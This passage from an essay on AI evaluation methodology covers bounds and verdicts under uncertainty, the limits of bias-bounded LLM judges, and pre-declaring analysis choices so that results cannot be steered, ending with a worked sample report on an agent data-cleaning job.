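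Sampling produces a distribution, but its shape may come from guesses. Suppose the evaluator has no calibration set and assumes a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate between 0.85 and 0.95. If every value in that range is equally likely, the harm rate has a 37 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, once the evaluator discards the impossible draws. If the true negative rate instead follows a bell curve centred on 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.025, the chance is 21 per cent. Readers may mistake either figure for a finding, although the two differ only because of the assumed shape.

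The economist Charles Manski's method of partial identification does not require a distribution. It gives every value consistent with the data and with stated limits on the errors. If the true negative rate is between 0.85 and 0.95 and the true positive rate is between 0.8 and 1, the harm rate is between 0 and 8.8 per cent. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses such bounds for panels of language models and takes the limits from outside calibration data.

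Bounds are especially useful where some outputs have no calibration data. In an example from *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the records that an evaluator can correct contribute 0.445 to an agent's overall rate. The other 20 per cent, which are long records, could add anything from 0 to 0.20, so the rate is between 0.445 and 0.645. The true rate is 0.525. Applying the error rates from short records to the long ones gives 0.431, which is below the lower bound.

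Readers can mistake the midpoint of the bounds for the best estimate. For the harm judge, the midpoint is 4.4 per cent, more than twice the true rate. Bounds are also only as trustworthy as the limits used to calculate them, and when several stages are uncertain, they are often too wide to guide a decision.

The simplest way to report uncertainty is as a verdict. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing clinical prediction systems, compares 95 per cent intervals with thresholds and reports a pass, a fail or "inconclusive". A diabetes model tested on 4,096 people from a US health survey received inconclusive verdicts. The harm judge's corrected interval would also give an inconclusive verdict, because it includes the 5 per cent threshold.

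Allowing an inconclusive verdict is honest, but it rewards developers who test too little. If a system produces 4 harmful outputs in 50, the interval runs from 2 to 19 per cent and the verdict is inconclusive. At the same rate in 1,000 outputs, 80 are harmful, the interval narrows to 6 to 10 per cent, and the system fails. Evaluators should therefore say in advance what follows from an inconclusive result, such as more testing before release.

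### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) offers a guarantee that needs no human labels. The evaluator makes changes that should not affect a score, such as reformatting an answer, and measures how far the judge's scores typically move (Δ). The method then adds random noise to the scores so that the probability of another change of the same kind moving the noisy scores by more than a tolerance τ is at most δ.

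One might expect a more biased judge to need more noise, but the formula works the other way. The largest standard deviation it permits for the noise is:

σ = (τ − Δ√(2/δ)) / √(2(d + 2√(d·ln(2/δ)) + 2·ln(2/δ)))

where d is the number of scores. With τ = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and d = 500, the limit is 0.014 when Δ is zero and 0.006 when Δ is 0.02. Once Δ exceeds 0.035, no amount of noise qualifies. Any smaller amount of noise also satisfies the guarantee, so the noise cannot be what protects against bias.

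A sensitive judge passes because the method first shrinks all its scores towards a central value. If Δ is 1, the scores must shrink to about 3.5 per cent of their original spread, so answers that scored 4 and 8 end up no more than 0.14 apart. This reduces the real differences between answers along with the effect of formatting. Shrinking every score by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so any favouritism in the old ranking remains. It also helps explain why the new rankings correlate at 0.61 to 0.99 with the old ones.

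A judge that adds 2 points to every answer passes, because reformatting does not change its scores and Δ is therefore zero. A judge that gives everything full marks also passes. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that they make "no claims about absolute accuracy" for the method.

As defined, the guarantee is also limited to a change in one answer in the batch. A judge biased toward one model's formatting will favour all 500 of that model's answers. If each score moves by the same amount, the total change, by the method's measure, is about 22 times as large as for one answer. Δ is still worth reporting as a test of stability, alongside error rates from human labels.

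### Declaring choices in advance

An evaluator who chooses the ranges, weights or definition of loss after seeing the results can often choose the conclusion. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* compares unreported choices of judge and prompt to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. It cites a study by Baumann and colleagues in which a dishonest researcher could reverse the direction of 68 per cent of significant effects by picking the right model and prompt.

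Exaggerating uncertainty is also a form of abuse. Saltelli and colleagues recall that tobacco companies played up doubts about the effects of smoking. An AI developer could similarly widen its uncertainty ranges until every bad result became inconclusive.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, study how a company can approve a change to an AI agent using records from before the change. They warn that the company could choose a loss, a margin of error or a value for interrupted tasks that favours approval. They propose declaring these choices and the decision rule before reading the results.

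One study tested two versions of a safety gate that blocks risky actions and lets the agent try again. Under the declared rule, a gate passed only if 95 per cent bounds showed a harm rate of at most 0.25 and a task success rate of at least 0.37. The harm-rate bounds from existing records were 0.244 to 0.345 for the first gate and 0.100 to 0.451 for the second. Both ranges included the 0.25 limit, so both verdicts were "undecided". The researchers then reran the blocked episodes from saved states and estimated harm rates of 0.279 and 0.158. The rule now rejected the first gate and approved the second, and live tests led to the same decisions.

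Assuming that each blocked action ends the task would have changed the outcome, because it gives the first gate a harm rate of 0.2445, just under the limit. A company that wanted that gate could have adopted this assumption after seeing the records, and it would have sounded reasonable.

Even if a company declares its choices in advance, it can choose a favourable definition of harm, or declare several studies and publish only the best. Letting outsiders set the ranges and weights would help with the first problem, and a public register of planned studies would expose the second. Evaluators also need to be able to fix mistakes they discover later. They can label the new analysis as unplanned, as Zhao and colleagues do with some of theirs, and print the planned result beside it.

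### A sample report

A report on the eight-run example could read as follows. The calibration details and the advance declaration are hypothetical.

This report estimates the net value of one data-cleaning job between two AI agents, in the units of the agents' payoffs, and does not cover other tasks. The judge's raw composite score was 0.4. On 200 similar jobs by an earlier version of the agents, the judge scored 0.1 higher than human raters on average. Correcting for this lowers the score to 0.3 and the mean net value from 0.4 to 0.2. Because the agents have changed since the calibration, the analysis allows for a further error of 0.1 in either direction.

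The steepness of the probability curve and the harm to outsiders if the job goes badly can each be 1 or 3. Both ranges are guesses. The three inputs are independent and each has two equally likely values, which gives eight runs. The evaluators fixed these ranges and a decision rule before seeing any scores. The job is acceptable if its value is positive in all eight runs and unacceptable if it is negative in all eight. Any other result is inconclusive.

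The last three columns of the table give each input's first-order index, followed by its total effect.

| Value choice | Mean | Range | Verdict | Judge | Curve | Harm size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs, leaving out harm to outsiders | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.3 | Acceptable | 28%, 33% | 67%, 72% | 0%, 0% |
| Sum of payoffs, counting that harm once | 0.2 | −0.7 to 1.1 | Inconclusive | 15%, 19% | 37%, 41% | 43%, 45% |
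| Payoff of the worst-off party | −0.7 | −1.4 to −0.2 | Unacceptable | 5%, 7% | 11%, 15% | 80%, 84% |

Readers who add up the payoffs can choose how much weight to give the harm. The mean falls to zero when harm to outsiders counts about 1.3 times as much as an equal loss to the agents.

If harm counts once, better data could settle the verdict. Under the other two value choices, the verdict is the same in all eight runs, so better data would change it only if one of the ranges is wrong.
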